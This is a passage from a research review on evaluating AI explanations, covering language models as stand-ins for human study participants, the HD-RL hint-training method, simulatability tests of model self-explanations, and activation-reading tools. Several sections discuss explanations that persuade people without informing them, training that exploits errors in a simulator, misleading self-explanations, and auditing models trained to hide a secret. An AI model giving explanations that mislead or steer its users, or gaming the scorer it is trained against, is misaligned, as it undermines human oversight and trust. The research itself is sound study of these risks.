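The model ranks two explanations correctly if its errors on them differ by less than people's scores do. In one of the human studies, people who learned to judge blood alcohol levels scored 63.6% with counterfactual explanations, 61.4% with causal ones and 59.0% with neither. A model that scored 20 points too high in every condition would still get the order right, but one that scored 20 points too high with causal explanations and 17 too high with counterfactual ones would reverse the top two.

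All 14 models tended to agree with people overall, and the OpenAI and Qwen models agreed most. The hardest test came from a study in which 70 healthcare professionals used one of three dashboards to improve an AI's training data. Twelve models had a positive rank correlation with the human ranking, but only five had a confidence interval entirely above zero. With three dashboards, even a random ranking has a positive correlation half the time and matches perfectly one time in six. Kenny and colleagues also treated the human ranking as certain and calculated the intervals from the models' answers alone. Where human averages differ by two points, repeating the study with new people could change the ranking.

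*The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026) compared 14 language models with 216 people who rated explanations of recommendations. Some models agreed moderately with people's rankings, but ratings varied significantly more among people than among models. A simulated sample with too little variation makes small differences between explanations look more certain than they are.

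### Do language models react to meaning as people do?

Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* that a model can match people on familiar questions and fail on new ones. They took 30 moral scenarios from earlier studies and changed a few words in each to alter its meaning. Four language models and 374 people then rated how ethical each action was, from −4 to 4. One model, Centaur, is a version of Llama 3.1 further trained on about 10 million human responses from psychology experiments.

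| Rater | Correlation with people, original wording | Correlation with people, new wording | Average change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.25 |

People disapproved of cutting off a local elder's beard to shame him (−2.9) but were roughly neutral about cutting it off to shave him (0.5). GPT-4o-mini rated both at about −3.9. Explanations can also differ by one decisive word, such as whether a high income counted for or against an applicant. A model used in place of human participants can't predict which explanation would help if it misses that word.

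Schröder and colleagues chose changes that would matter to people, so the size of the drop isn't typical of rewording in general. The four models are also much less capable than those of late 2026, which may well detect a changed word. But detecting such changes wouldn't necessarily make a model a better substitute for human participants, because a strong model may also solve tasks that people can't.

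In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) take up the same dispute and look for conditions under which simulated participants would be acceptable. Some of the evidence they review is favourable. In a replication of 156 experiments, language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects. Simulated and human effect sizes correlated at about 0.5 in that collection and about 0.85 in another of 70 experiments. But the models exaggerated the effects and produced significant results for up to 83% of those that had not been significant with people.

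That last figure matters because most explanations seem to help little. Suppose only one in five works. If a stand-in detects 81% of those and wrongly approves 83% of the rest, about 20% of the explanations it approves will work. That is the same share as before the screening, so the developer learns nothing. This is a worst case, because both percentages are the highest among the models tested and may not belong to the same model. It still shows why a stand-in has to be tested on explanations that failed with people as well as those that succeeded.

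Hullman and colleagues set two conditions for replacing people altogether. The model must not have seen the test scenarios in training, and its errors must not distort the quantity being estimated, as they would if they were larger for one explanation than for another. Checking the second condition requires the human data that the researcher hoped to avoid collecting. They therefore favour statistical calibration, which combines many simulated answers with a smaller number of human ones. A simple version is:

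corrected effect = average predicted effect over all cases + average (human effect − predicted effect) over the cases tested with people

Suppose a model predicts an average gain of 12 points for 1,000 explanations. Researchers pick 100 of them at random and test them with people. For those 100, the model predicted an average gain of 13 points, but people gained 6. The correction is −7, so the estimate for all 1,000 is 5 points. A small human sample is enough to remove the model's error if that error is similar from case to case. If it varies widely, the correction is uncertain and the model does little to reduce the amount of human testing needed.

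### A simulator trained on human decisions

*Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (Shu, Guo and colleagues, including Hullman, October 2026) builds human data into the stand-in for participants. The study's human participants decided whether a person or an AI had written a short Reddit post. The researchers collected 2,260 posts from before the release of ChatGPT, then had GPT-5.4 summarise each post and write a new one from the summary. Each explanation listed two to six hints, such as informal language or neatly balanced contrasts, without stating an answer.

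The method, called HD-RL, works as follows:

1. Three language models wrote hints, and 2,452 volunteers used them in 21,263 decisions.
2. The language model Qwen 3.6 converted each post and its hints into a long list of numbers. Five small neural networks learned to predict from these numbers how likely a person was to answer "AI". Their average is the decision simulator.
3. A copy of Qwen 3.6 learned to write better hints. It wrote eight sets for each new post, and the simulator estimated how likely a person was to answer correctly with each set. The training made high-scoring hints more likely, with a penalty for length and another for drifting too far from the original model.
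4. A further experiment tested the new hints on people.

The reward in the third step was the natural logarithm of the estimated probability of a correct answer. Raising that probability from 0.2 to 0.3 therefore increased the reward more than raising it from 0.7 to 0.8, so the training concentrated on posts that people usually got wrong.

On posts kept out of its training, the simulator had a log loss of 0.57, where lower is better. Always predicting 50% would score 0.69, and a version given only the post scored 0.67, so nearly all of the simulator's ability to predict people's answers came from the hints. It was harder to compare two sets of hints for the same post: the simulator picked the set that had led to more correct answers 64.1% of the time, counting ties as half. Each set had received only about four human decisions, so chance often determined which one looked better.

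### From chance to 63.8%

In the final experiment, 1,277 people made 14,789 decisions about 678 posts that had played no part in the training. Each person saw one type of hint or none. The accuracies below are estimates that allow for differences between people and between posts:

| Hints | Human-written posts | AI-written posts | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | 45.4% | 50.2% |
| Untrained model | 59.9% | 42.4% | 51.2% |
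| Untrained model, shown examples of good and bad hints | 63.3% | 42.6% | 53.1% |
| Trained on human preferences | 62.9% | 44.9% | 54.0% |
| Trained to classify the posts correctly | 61.1% | 48.2% | 54.7% |
| Trained on a language model's decisions | 61.9% | 48.3% | 55.2% |
| Trained on human decisions (HD-RL) | 66.7% | 60.8% | 63.8% |

Hints from HD-RL raised accuracy by 13.6 points over no hints, and people scored above 50% on AI-written posts only with these hints. Shu and colleagues repeated the method with speeches from the US Congress, asking people to guess the speaker's party. Accuracy was 50.7% without hints, 51.2% with hints from an untrained model that had seen examples, and 61.7% with hints from HD-RL.

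The Reddit comparison has a design flaw. The researchers assigned participants at random but didn't run all the conditions on the website at the same time, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The groups also ranged in size from 38 to 350 people. The comparison between human and synthetic training data is among the safer ones because each of those groups had more than 300 participants.

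Human preferences were a poor training target. People preferred the hints trained on preferences to the original ones 62.2% of the time, but these hints raised accuracy by less than four points. In the preference data, when two sets of hints for an AI-written post disagreed about whether the author was an AI or a human, people chose the correct set only 50.8% of the time. They tended to choose much longer hints.

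### A participant who knows too much

Shu and colleagues produced the synthetic version by replacing all 21,263 human decisions with decisions by Qwen 3.6. With the same original hints, the model was right 76.4% of the time and people 51.3%, but both were about 20 percentage points more accurate on human-written posts than on AI-written ones.

The researchers suspect that the model could already recognise AI writing. If so, good and useless hints would have led it to similar answers, which would have provided little useful information for training. This is a general problem with capable stand-ins, because an explanation matters most to someone who can't do the task without it, and a stronger model is less likely to need it. By Kenny and colleagues' reasoning, a constant advantage of 25 points would do no harm, but an advantage that makes the explanation unnecessary would hide the effect they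 want to rank.

A better prompt might narrow the gap. The published prompt was to decide who had written the text, with no instruction to answer as an ordinary reader would. The experiment therefore shows how a capable model performs when it does the user's task as well as it can, but not how well a model could imitate someone less skilled.

### Did the hints inform people or steer them?

Shu and colleagues had another language model classify hints by the author they suggested. In the first round of data, people identified AI-written posts 65.3% of the time when the hints suggested an AI and 37.3% when they suggested a human. After HD-RL, 81.4% of the hints for AI-written posts suggested an AI, compared with less than 40% for every other method.

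These figures allow a rough check on why HD-RL worked. If people responded only to the direction of the hints, as strongly as in the first round, their accuracy on AI-written posts would be:

0.814 × 65.3% + 0.186 × 37.3% = 60.1%

The measured accuracy was 60.8%, so the direction of the hints could account for almost the whole result on these posts, even if people understood nothing about AI writing. A plain "probably AI" message might have worked as well. The researchers left out such verdicts because people tend to anchor on them, but they had no group that saw only a verdict. The model they trained to classify the posts was right 85.6% of the time, so anyone who accepted its answers would have beaten every group in the experiment.

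### Learning which explanations to withhold

A model of people's responses can also be used to decide when to show no explanation. This would have helped with the 33 photographs in Yang and colleagues' experiment where saliency maps lowered accuracy. *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system, REX, that estimates an explanation's quality. If the estimate is too low, REX withholds both the explanation and the AI's prediction and passes the case to a person.

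To train and test REX, the researchers used an AI that predicts whether a football shot will result in a goal. They collected five human ratings for each of 1,050 explanations, then removed unreliable raters and explanations on which raters disagreed. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that REX ranks a randomly chosen good explanation above a randomly chosen poor one. Guessing would score 0.5. REX scored 0.64, and the best alternative, which also learns from human ratings, scored 0.53. REX scored between 0.67 and 0.99 on five other datasets, but their ratings were simulated and depended partly on measures of faithfulness and stability that REX received as inputs. The score of 0.64 is therefore a better guide to how well REX predicts people's ratings.

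The ratings may be the wrong target, because raters said how far they agreed with an explanation, not whether it had helped them decide. Someone who sees ResNet-50 call a barn a flagpole because of its weathervane will probably disagree with that explanation, even though it reveals the mistake. REX could learn to withhold such explanations. It would at least withhold the wrong prediction too, but the user would lose the chance to learn how the AI goes wrong. A simulator like the one in HD-RL could choose explanations by predicted accuracy instead, though it would need to get better at comparing explanations of the same case.

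### When the simulator becomes the target

Training explanations against a simulator favours those it scores highly. Some score highly because they help people, and others because the simulator is wrong about them. The longer the training, the more of the second group it can find. Shu and colleagues' figures show signs of this. The table compares the simulator's predictions with people's raw accuracy:

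| Hints | Simulator's prediction | People |
|---|---|---|
| Trained against this simulator (HD-RL) | 71.2% | 63.7% |
| Trained on a language model's decisions | 55.1% | 55.1% |
| Trained to classify the posts correctly | 48.4% | 54.7% |
| Trained on human preferences | 51.4% | 54.3% |

Shu and colleagues conclude that the simulator closely matched people's results, with an average error of 4.5 points. But the only hints it overrated were those trained to score well with it. HD-RL did beat the synthetic version with real people, but by under 9 points rather than the 16 the simulator predicted.

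Explanations can also raise the score by persuading. HD-RL rewards correct answers during training, when the researchers know who wrote each post. Afterwards, the model writes its hints from the post alone. When it misjudges the author, hints that people readily follow will lead them to the wrong answer. Persuasive explanations could also serve a goal other than accuracy. Shu and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Zhuoyan Li and Ming Yin used models of human behaviour to alter feature attributions and steer people towards chosen decisions. HD-RL's reward does not measure whether an explanation matches how the model reached its output. In the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) warns that an explanation can be readable and persuasive without such a match.

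Researchers could test in two ways whether training is exploiting the simulator's errors. They could show samples of the explanations to new people at several points during training, and stop when the predicted accuracy keeps rising but people's actual accuracy doesn't. They could also score the explanations with a second simulator, built on a different language model and trained on answers from different people. If only the first simulator's scores improve, the improvement is probably an error, although this test would miss any errors the two simulators share.

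Other tests would separate persuasion from information:

- Show some users only a verdict. If they do as well as users with the full explanation, the reasons added nothing to their accuracy.
- Train another version to make people answer wrongly. If it succeeds as easily as the original helps them, people can't distinguish good reasons from bad ones.
- Remove the explanations afterwards, as Pruthi and colleagues do with their students. People who have learned what AI writing looks like should do better on new posts without hints.
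- Report separately the cases where the explainer is wrong. An informative explanation gives users a chance to notice the error, while a persuasive one makes them less accurate than they would have been without it.

The original hints seem to fail the last of these tests. When the hints suggested a human author for an AI-written post, people were right 37.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for people who later judged other AI-written posts without hints.

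## Do explanations of language models help anyone predict what those models will do?

Language models can explain their own answers. A developer who reads such an explanation might hope to learn how the model will answer a slightly different question.

Researchers test whether explanations help with prediction by using a form of counterfactual simulation in which a predictor, either a person or another AI system, forecasts a model's answer to a changed input. Suppose a language model reads a description of a patient, answers that he has heart disease, and gives his age as the main reason. The predictor reads the description, answer and explanation, then forecasts the model's answer for the same patient at a younger age. The researchers compare the predictor's accuracy with and without the explanation, showing it the model's first answer in both cases.

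### Early tests and ALMANACS

Hase and Bansal used this kind of test on simpler classifiers. Yanda Chen and colleagues adapted it to language models in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), but they measured prediction accuracy only with the explanation, so their results don't show how much the explanation helped.

An example from that work also shows how a badly chosen follow-up question can spoil the test. A model's explanation is that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the hummingbird weighs two grams and the pea weighs one. If the follow-up question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, the predictor needs to know what weight the model would give for a dollar bill, which the explanation doesn't mention.

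*ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) automated the comparison with and without explanations. The benchmark asks yes-or-no questions on 12 safety-related topics, such as power seeking and harmful requests. Each question is a short scenario with five blanks, and some of the phrases that fill them appear only in the test. The benchmark avoids questions with an objectively correct answer, because a predictor could get those right without knowing anything about the model.

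GPT-4 made the predictions. Before each test question, it received ten similar questions with the model's probability of answering "yes" to each, and in some conditions an explanation of each answer. As in Hase and Bansal's experiment, it never received an explanation for the test question itself. Mills and colleagues scored the forecasts by KL divergence, which measures the gap between two sets of probabilities and is zero for a perfect forecast.

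One study tested four kinds of explanation: a similar question with a different answer, the model's own reasoning, and lists of influential words from two attribution methods. None reliably helped. For one of the two models, the average score was 0.10 without explanations and 0.09 or 0.10 with them. For the other, it was 0.08 without explanations and between 0.08 and 0.10 with them.

GPT-4 could use a good explanation. When the researchers replaced the language model with a simple formula, a vague description of the formula cut GPT-4's score, where lower is better, from 0.54 to 0.30, and the exact weights cut it to 0.16. Ten people also made forecasts for 375 of the questions, and explanations made no clear difference to their overall results either. The models that wrote the explanations had only three billion and seven billion parameters, so these results are weak evidence about self-explanations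 from later models.

### The share of errors that an explanation removes

Another common way to test self-explanations is to plant a hint in the question, such as a suggested answer, and see whether the model admits to following it. Newer models are less likely to fall for such hints, so these tests have become less informative. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured prediction instead. Their score is called normalised simulatability gain (NSG):

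NSG = (accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

The bottom of the fraction is the predictor's error rate without the explanation, so NSG is the share of errors that the explanation removes. For example, predictors forecast GPT-5.2's answers correctly 72.50% of the time without its explanations and 82.05% of the time with them:

NSG = (0.8205 − 0.7250) / (1 − 0.7250) = 0.0955 / 0.2750 = 0.347

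The explanations removed about a third of the errors. An NSG of 1 would mean that they removed all of them, and a negative NSG means that they added errors. Because NSG divides the gain in accuracy by the error rate without explanations, it can rank two models differently than the gain alone does. Gemini 3 Pro's explanations raised accuracy by 8.1 points and Gemini 3 Flash's by 7.8, but Flash had the higher NSG (31% against 28%) because its answers were easier to predict without explanations.

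Mayne and colleagues took 1,000 pairs of cases from each of seven datasets, on subjects such as heart disease, employees who might resign, and moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit. Except in the moral dilemmas, each pair consisted of two real records that differed in at most two features. Eighteen language models answered questions about the cases and explained their answers. Five models, including four of the eighteen, forecast how the eighteen would answer.

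Every model's explanations helped on average, raising predictors' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points (an NSG of 11% to 37%). The smallest model had the lowest score, but among the commercial models size made no clear difference. The subject mattered more, with an average NSG of 43% for diabetes and 6% for moral dilemmas. On the dilemmas, Gemma 3 12B's explanations increased predictors' errors by 30%.

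The benefit also depended on the predictor. The last column below follows from the published accuracies:

| Predictor | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 76.9% | 34% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 66.9% | 77.8% | 33% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.2% | 79.5% | 36% |
| GPT-5 mini | 77.9% | 83.2% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.4% | 84.2% | 23% |

Explanations removed a smaller share of errors for the two strongest predictors, which also made fewer errors to begin with. This comparison is approximate because those two seem to have predicted fewer cases than the others. Weaker predictors may have gained more because they predicted too many changes. When a model had kept its answer, Qwen3-32B wrongly predicted a change 39% of the time without an explanation and 20% with one. For Gemini 3 Flash, the figures were 17% and 12%. Some of the gain may therefore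 come from explanations making a predictor less likely to predict changes, which they could do without revealing much about the model.

### Do models know something about themselves?

To test whether any plausible explanation would work as well, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would resign. GPT-5.2 attributed this mainly to the employee's short time at the company, and Claude to a mixture of low salary, junior position, age and education. The models disagreed about the follow-up employee, who had been there longer and was better educated. All five predictors forecast each model's answer correctly from its own explanation and wrongly from the other model's.

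Such cases were not typical. The GPT-5 models' own explanations removed 35.9% of errors, and borrowed ones removed 31.7%. Across the five families, self-explanations removed between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points more errors than borrowed ones. The difference was statistically reliable in each family, and Mayne and colleagues take it as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. But borrowed explanations still provided about 88% to 95% of the benefit of self-explanations.

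This casts doubt on the researchers' claim that NSG measures faithfulness. A borrowed explanation can't describe what happened inside the model that gave the answer, yet it scores nearly as well as that model's own explanation. The small advantage of the model's own explanation doesn't require the model to observe its own workings either. A model that has learned that age is important in heart disease will probably use age in its diagnoses and also mention age when it explains them.

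Mayne and colleagues classed between 5% and 15% of the explanations as highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors were wrong after reading them. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car drive on and kill four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. Anyone who had believed its explanation would have predicted that it would let the car drive on. These percentages may overstate how often explanations mislead, because they include cases where the predictors would have been wrong even without the explanation.

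### People became more confident but barely more accurate

All the predictors in that study were language models. Hong and Roth (2026) tested people as well in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* Their 28 volunteers were students, most of whom often used language models. They saw a yes-or-no general-knowledge question with GPT-4's answer, and predicted GPT-4's answer to a follow-up question. They then did this again, but were also shown GPT-4's explanation of its first answer.

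Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, which is an NSG of about 5%. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The results for each kind of follow-up question, with 100 questions in each row, were:

| Follow-up question | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Adds a relevant fact | 76% | 82% |
| Replaces a key term with a similar or broader one | 76% | 80% |
| Changes a word such as "all" to "some" | 82% | 84% |
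| Changes an assumption in order to reverse the answer | 36% | 40% |
| Written freely by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| Written freely by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Written freely by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |

The overall gain is about 15 more correct answers out of 700. If the answers were independent, the true effect could be anything from a loss of about 3 percentage points to a gain of about 7. Everyone answered without explanations first, so practice may have contributed to the gain. Confidence rose much more than accuracy, relative to its scale, and the accuracy figures don't justify that rise.

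Participants wrote down their reasons for each forecast, and Hong and Roth chose examples to illustrate what had happened. Explanations helped when they stated a criterion that also applied to the follow-up question. One participant read that a national programme offers free or cheap lunches to eligible pupils, and used this to work out what GPT-4 would say about who is guaranteed a school lunch.

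Explanations were of little use when the follow-up question changed something they hadn't covered. In one explanation, GPT-4 described buying a Boeing 737 as possible "if all conditions align". The follow-up changed the conditions, and the participant couldn't tell whether GPT-4 would still describe it as possible. Explanations also added nothing when the follow-up was so close to the original question that people had already assumed the same answer.

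Explanations did harm when a plausible detail distracted people from a correct first guess. After reading a comparison between mail carriers and more dangerous jobs, one participant concluded that GPT-4 would judge police work dangerous, but that detail didn't determine GPT-4's answer.

### Why the AI judges seemed to gain so much more

Hong and Roth gave the same kind of test to two language models. Explanations raised the accuracy of GPT-3.5 by about 30 points and of GPT-4.1 by about 15, compared with 2 points for people. However, people had to answer every question, while the two models could decline, and each refusal counted as an error.

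On one set of questions, much of the apparent benefit of explanations came from GPT-4.1 answering more often. It answered 76.8% of the questions without an explanation and 91.9% with one, while its accuracy on the questions it answered rose only from 86.0% to 88.1%. With refusals counted as errors, its accuracy rose by 15 points, from 66.0% to 80.9%. If each refusal had been replaced by a coin toss, the expected gain would have been about 7 points.

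The judges' answers were also a poor guide to individual people's answers. The published agreement rates, 60.1% without explanations and 59.1% with them, are for GPT-3.5, the weaker judge. Averaging the detailed results for GPT-4.1 gives about 57% in both conditions, where random guessing would give 50%. When a follow-up changed an assumption, GPT-3.5 agreed with people in only about a third of cases. Like the stand-ins for human participants discussed earlier, a judge can perform well at the task without making the same predictions as people.

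### Attributions in words and models' own reasoning

Hong and Roth's June 2026 comparison of explanation formats also used only AI predictors. Three small language models answered questions about encyclopedia passages, and GPT-5 mini then forecast their answers to other questions about the same passages. An attribution helped when it quoted the most influential sentence but not when it listed single words.

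The models' own explanations varied just as widely in how much they helped. Step-by-step reasoning that a model produced before answering raised the predictor's accuracy by 18 to 24 percentage points, while a justification it gave after answering raised accuracy by only 3 to 4.5 points. The influential sentence was more useful than such a justification.

For Llama 3, the most influential sentence gave a gain of 17 points, compared with about 4.5 for a randomly chosen sentence. The attribution method therefore did more than supply extra text. But with a different predictor, DeepSeek-R1, the gain from the influential sentence fell to 4 points, while the gain from step-by-step reasoning was still 18.

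A more basic difficulty is that the instructions Hong and Roth printed for the predictor include both questions and the model's first answer, but not the passage. An explanation that quotes or summarises the passage therefore helps the predictor answer the follow-up question for itself. In the Office of Western Medicine example, the reasoning revealed that the passage doesn't mention an Eastern office. This information helps predict the answer of any competent reader of the passage, however it reasons. Consistent with this, Llama's reasoning raised accuracy by 24 points for Llama's own answers and by 18 points for the other two models' answers.

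This may also be why the results on step-by-step reasoning differ from those of Mayne and colleagues, who found that a model's final explanation was more useful than its reasoning. Their predictors always saw the full case. The reasoning in their study was also far longer, averaging 722 words, compared with 135 for the explanations and about 33 for the reasoning in the June comparison, so the important points may have been harder to find.

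### Tools that read a model's activations

A self-explanation might leave out something visible inside the model. As a language model reads and writes, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, and researchers have built tools to translate these into words. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such tools help an AI predictor.

The researchers began with unexpected behaviour in ordinary conversations. In one, Gemma 3 27B had to explain code containing a function, randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 attempts, it gave the wrong range for the numbers the function returns. When the researchers renamed the two inputs "a" and "b", it made the mistake once in 30 attempts. The model had apparently assumed a range based on the names "max" and "min" that didn't match the function's arithmetic.

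An AI investigator found thousands of such cases and tried several edits to each prompt. The predictor saw the original conversation and one edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would substantially change how often the behaviour occurred. The investigator had thought even the edits that made no difference were worth trying, so they were hard to rule out.

In some conditions, the predictor could also consult one of three tools up to five times:

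- An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.
- A natural-language autoencoder writes a description of the activation at a chosen word.
- A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation into features, each with a short label.

The scores for Gemma are AUROCs, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

| Information | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
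|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

Gemini did no better with any of the tools than with the conversation alone, and did considerably worse with two of them. Karvonen and colleagues also varied the number of consultations and the instructions, and repeated the test on a second model, Qwen3-8B, but found no gain in any version.

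### Why the same tools work on specially trained models

These tools have helped in auditing games, where researchers train a model to have a hidden quirk and an auditor tries to find it. If a model has learned to keep a certain word secret, for example, the auditor can use a tool to look for a concept that is active in the model but absent from the conversation. That concept may well be the secret. Narrow training of this kind tends to leave conspicuous traces.

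When Gemma misreads randomNum, nothing stands out in the same way. The cause is a pair of words in the prompt, which the model would presumably represent whether or not they caused the mistake. The predictor needs to know which of the many things in the prompt made the difference. The tools' descriptions usually mentioned both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. Of 479 edits that changed Gemma's behaviour, the autoencoder's descriptions stated the causal link for only three.

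Without that link, the predictor had to guess from whatever concepts appeared nearby. In one case, a user asked what goals streamers on the video platform Twitch set, without naming a channel. Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor concluded that changing the default would make no difference. In fact, changing it stopped the behaviour. Given only the conversation, the predictor had correctly identified the default setting as the source of the name.

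Some researchers value these tools more for suggesting possible causes than for choosing between those causes. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which a tool had suggested the cause of odd behaviour. They gave two older Claude models a description of each behaviour and asked for five guesses at its cause. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts, so the tool may not have been necessary.

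The test put interpretability research in general at a disadvantage because the predictor could read activations but not alter them. Altering them would have come close to running the experiment whose result it had to predict. The results therefore don't cover methods that change a model's activations and observe the effects.

### How far do the results conflict?

In their August study, Karvonen and colleagues found no benefit from self-explanations or from the activation tools, so the difference between these kinds of explanation doesn't fully explain the conflict with the February study by Mayne and colleagues. Both studies tested Qwen3-8B, whose explanations removed 29% of errors in the February study. Differences between the predictors don't easily explain the different results either. The August study used five, from the small Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8, and none gained from Qwen's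 explanations, whereas all five predictors in the February study gained on average.

The questions are the more likely reason. A patient's record has a short list of features, and the follow-up changes one or two of them, so an explanation that identifies which features mattered is likely to cover the change. In an ordinary conversation, any phrase could be responsible for the model's behaviour. The August study also selected surprising behaviour, where the obvious explanation is more likely to be wrong. In one case, Qwen3-8B picked the cartoon *Phineas and Ferb* from a list of 14 shows every time, and it mentioned the show's popularity in its reasoning. When the researchers moved the show from the top of the list to the bottom, Qwen picked it in only 4 of 30 attempts.

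The predictors in the August study also started with more information, because they had the model's whole response and not just a yes or no. That response may already have contained much of what they could learn from a self-explanation.

Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain their behaviour in the style of the investigator's reports. This helped weak predictors but made strong ones less accurate, because the explanations contained specific claims that were often false. In another test, they found no sign of privileged self-knowledge, because a model trained to predict how edits would change its own behaviour did no better than a different model trained on the same data. This doesn't rule out the advantage of a few points that Mayne and colleagues found for written explanations from models without such training.

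There is too little evidence from people to contradict the evidence from AI predictors. The 28 volunteers' results are consistent with a gain of about 5 points, which is what the strongest predictors in the February study achieved. In addition, the volunteers answered general-knowledge questions, and nobody has tested people on the medical and employment cases where AI predictors did well.

An AI predictor may also be the intended user of an explanation. If a developer uses one language model to monitor another, the gains measured with AI predictors apply directly, at least on similar cases, whether or not people would gain as much. For human supervisors, the clearest measured effect of self-explanations so far is increased confidence, which could lead them to check the model's next answer less carefully.

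## How much can an explanation improve a decision, in principle and in practice?

Users often want to understand an AI's output because they have a decision to make. For example, a physician who reads an AI's assessment of a chest X-ray still has to decide whether to order a biopsy. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo and colleagues argue that researchers should specify the decision an explanation is meant to support, then calculate how much that decision could be improved before recruiting study participants.

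### The decision task and the rational benchmark

A decision task, in their framework, consists of:

- an unknown fact, called the state, such as whether a patient has a disease
- the actions open to the user
- a score for each combination of action and state
- the probability of each combination of the state and the information a user might see.

The information usually includes the AI's input, its output and the explanation.

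Suppose 40% of patients have the disease. A biopsy scores 1 if the disease is present and 0 if it isn't. Skipping the biopsy scores 0.5 either way, because nobody finds out whether the disease was there. The expected score of a biopsy equals the patient's risk of having the disease, so a biopsy is the better choice when that risk is above 0.5.

The rational benchmark is the best average score that an ideal reasoner could reach with given information. This reasoner knows all the probabilities, updates them by Bayes' rule and always takes the action with the highest expected score. Suppose also that the X-ray reveals every case of the disease to someone who can read it perfectly, and that the explanation divides patients evenly into a group with a risk of 0.7 and a group with a risk of 0.1. The benchmarks are:

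| Information | Best policy | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | No biopsies | 0.5 |
| Explanation alone | Biopsy the high-risk half | 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.6 |
| X-ray | Biopsy everyone with the disease | 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7 |

These figures depend on the scores. If missing the disease were far more serious, so that skipping the biopsy scored only 0.05, the ideal reasoner would order a biopsy for everyone, because even a risk of 0.1 would justify one. The explanation would then be worth nothing by itself. Guo and colleagues suggest that evaluators who can't agree on the scores repeat the calculation for every level of risk at which a user might switch actions, and report the worst case.

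### Three values of an explanation

The framework attaches three quantities to an explanation:

theoretic value = benchmark with the AI's input − benchmark with no information

human-complementary value = benchmark with people's own judgements and the AI's input − benchmark with people's own judgements alone

behavioural value = people's average score with the explanation − their average score without it

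In the biopsy example, the theoretic value is 0.7 − 0.5, or 0.2. To find the human-complementary value, suppose physicians working alone divide patients into two equal groups, with true risks of 0.6 and 0.2. An ideal reasoner who knew only the physicians' judgements would average 0.55. Adding the X-ray would raise this to 0.7, so the human-complementary value is 0.15. The calculation assumes that any information people use shows up in their decisions.

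On real house sales, three facts about each house reduced the ideal reasoner's average pricing error by 24.2 percentage points. When the reasoner already had people's own price estimates, the same facts reduced the error by only 9 points, because people had already used much of that information in their estimates.

The behavioural value is the same thing as effectiveness, and researchers have to measure it. It can be negative. It can also exceed the theoretic value, because people may start out below the score for no information. A physician who ordered a biopsy for everyone would average 0.4. An explanation that led this physician to perfect decisions would add 0.3, although its theoretic value is only 0.2. The benchmark limits people's final score, so the limit on the improvement is:

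behavioural value ≤ benchmark with the AI's input − people's score without the explanation

Even this limit fails if users know something relevant that isn't in the AI's input, as a physician who has examined the patient might.

### Why an ideal reasoner gains nothing

Most explanation methods compute the explanation from the AI's input and output. Guo and colleagues prove that such an explanation adds nothing for an ideal reasoner who already has both. It can't lower the reasoner's score, because the reasoner can ignore it, and it can't raise the score, because the reasoner could have run the same method to produce it. A random element in the method, such as LIME's randomly altered copies, makes no difference, because random noise has no connection with the disease.

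The AI computes its output from the input, so by the same argument the ideal reasoner gains nothing from the AI itself. In the biopsy example, the explanation adds 0.1 for someone who has no other information and nothing for someone who can read everything in the X-ray.

Any benefit to people must therefore come from human limits. These include gaps in knowledge as well as faulty reasoning, because the ideal reasoner knows how every pattern in an X-ray relates to the disease, and physicians don't. Guo and colleagues describe users with different limits:

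- A misinformed user sees the X-ray but extracts only part of the information in it. An explanation may be easier to connect with the disease than the whole image is.
- A misoptimising user has accurate beliefs but sometimes chooses the wrong action, perhaps for lack of time. An explanation can help this user judge how likely the AI's answer is to be right, and so how much weight to give it.
- An uninformed user knows nothing about how X-rays or the AI's answers relate to the disease, and has nothing to compare the AI's reasons with. Only direct information about the answer helps, such as the probability that the AI is right.

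### When the unknown is the model itself

The proof requires a reasoner who can reproduce the explanation. An auditor usually can't, because the explanation also depends on the model, which the auditor is still trying to learn about. Two models can give the same answer to the same input for different reasons, and an explanation may then distinguish them.

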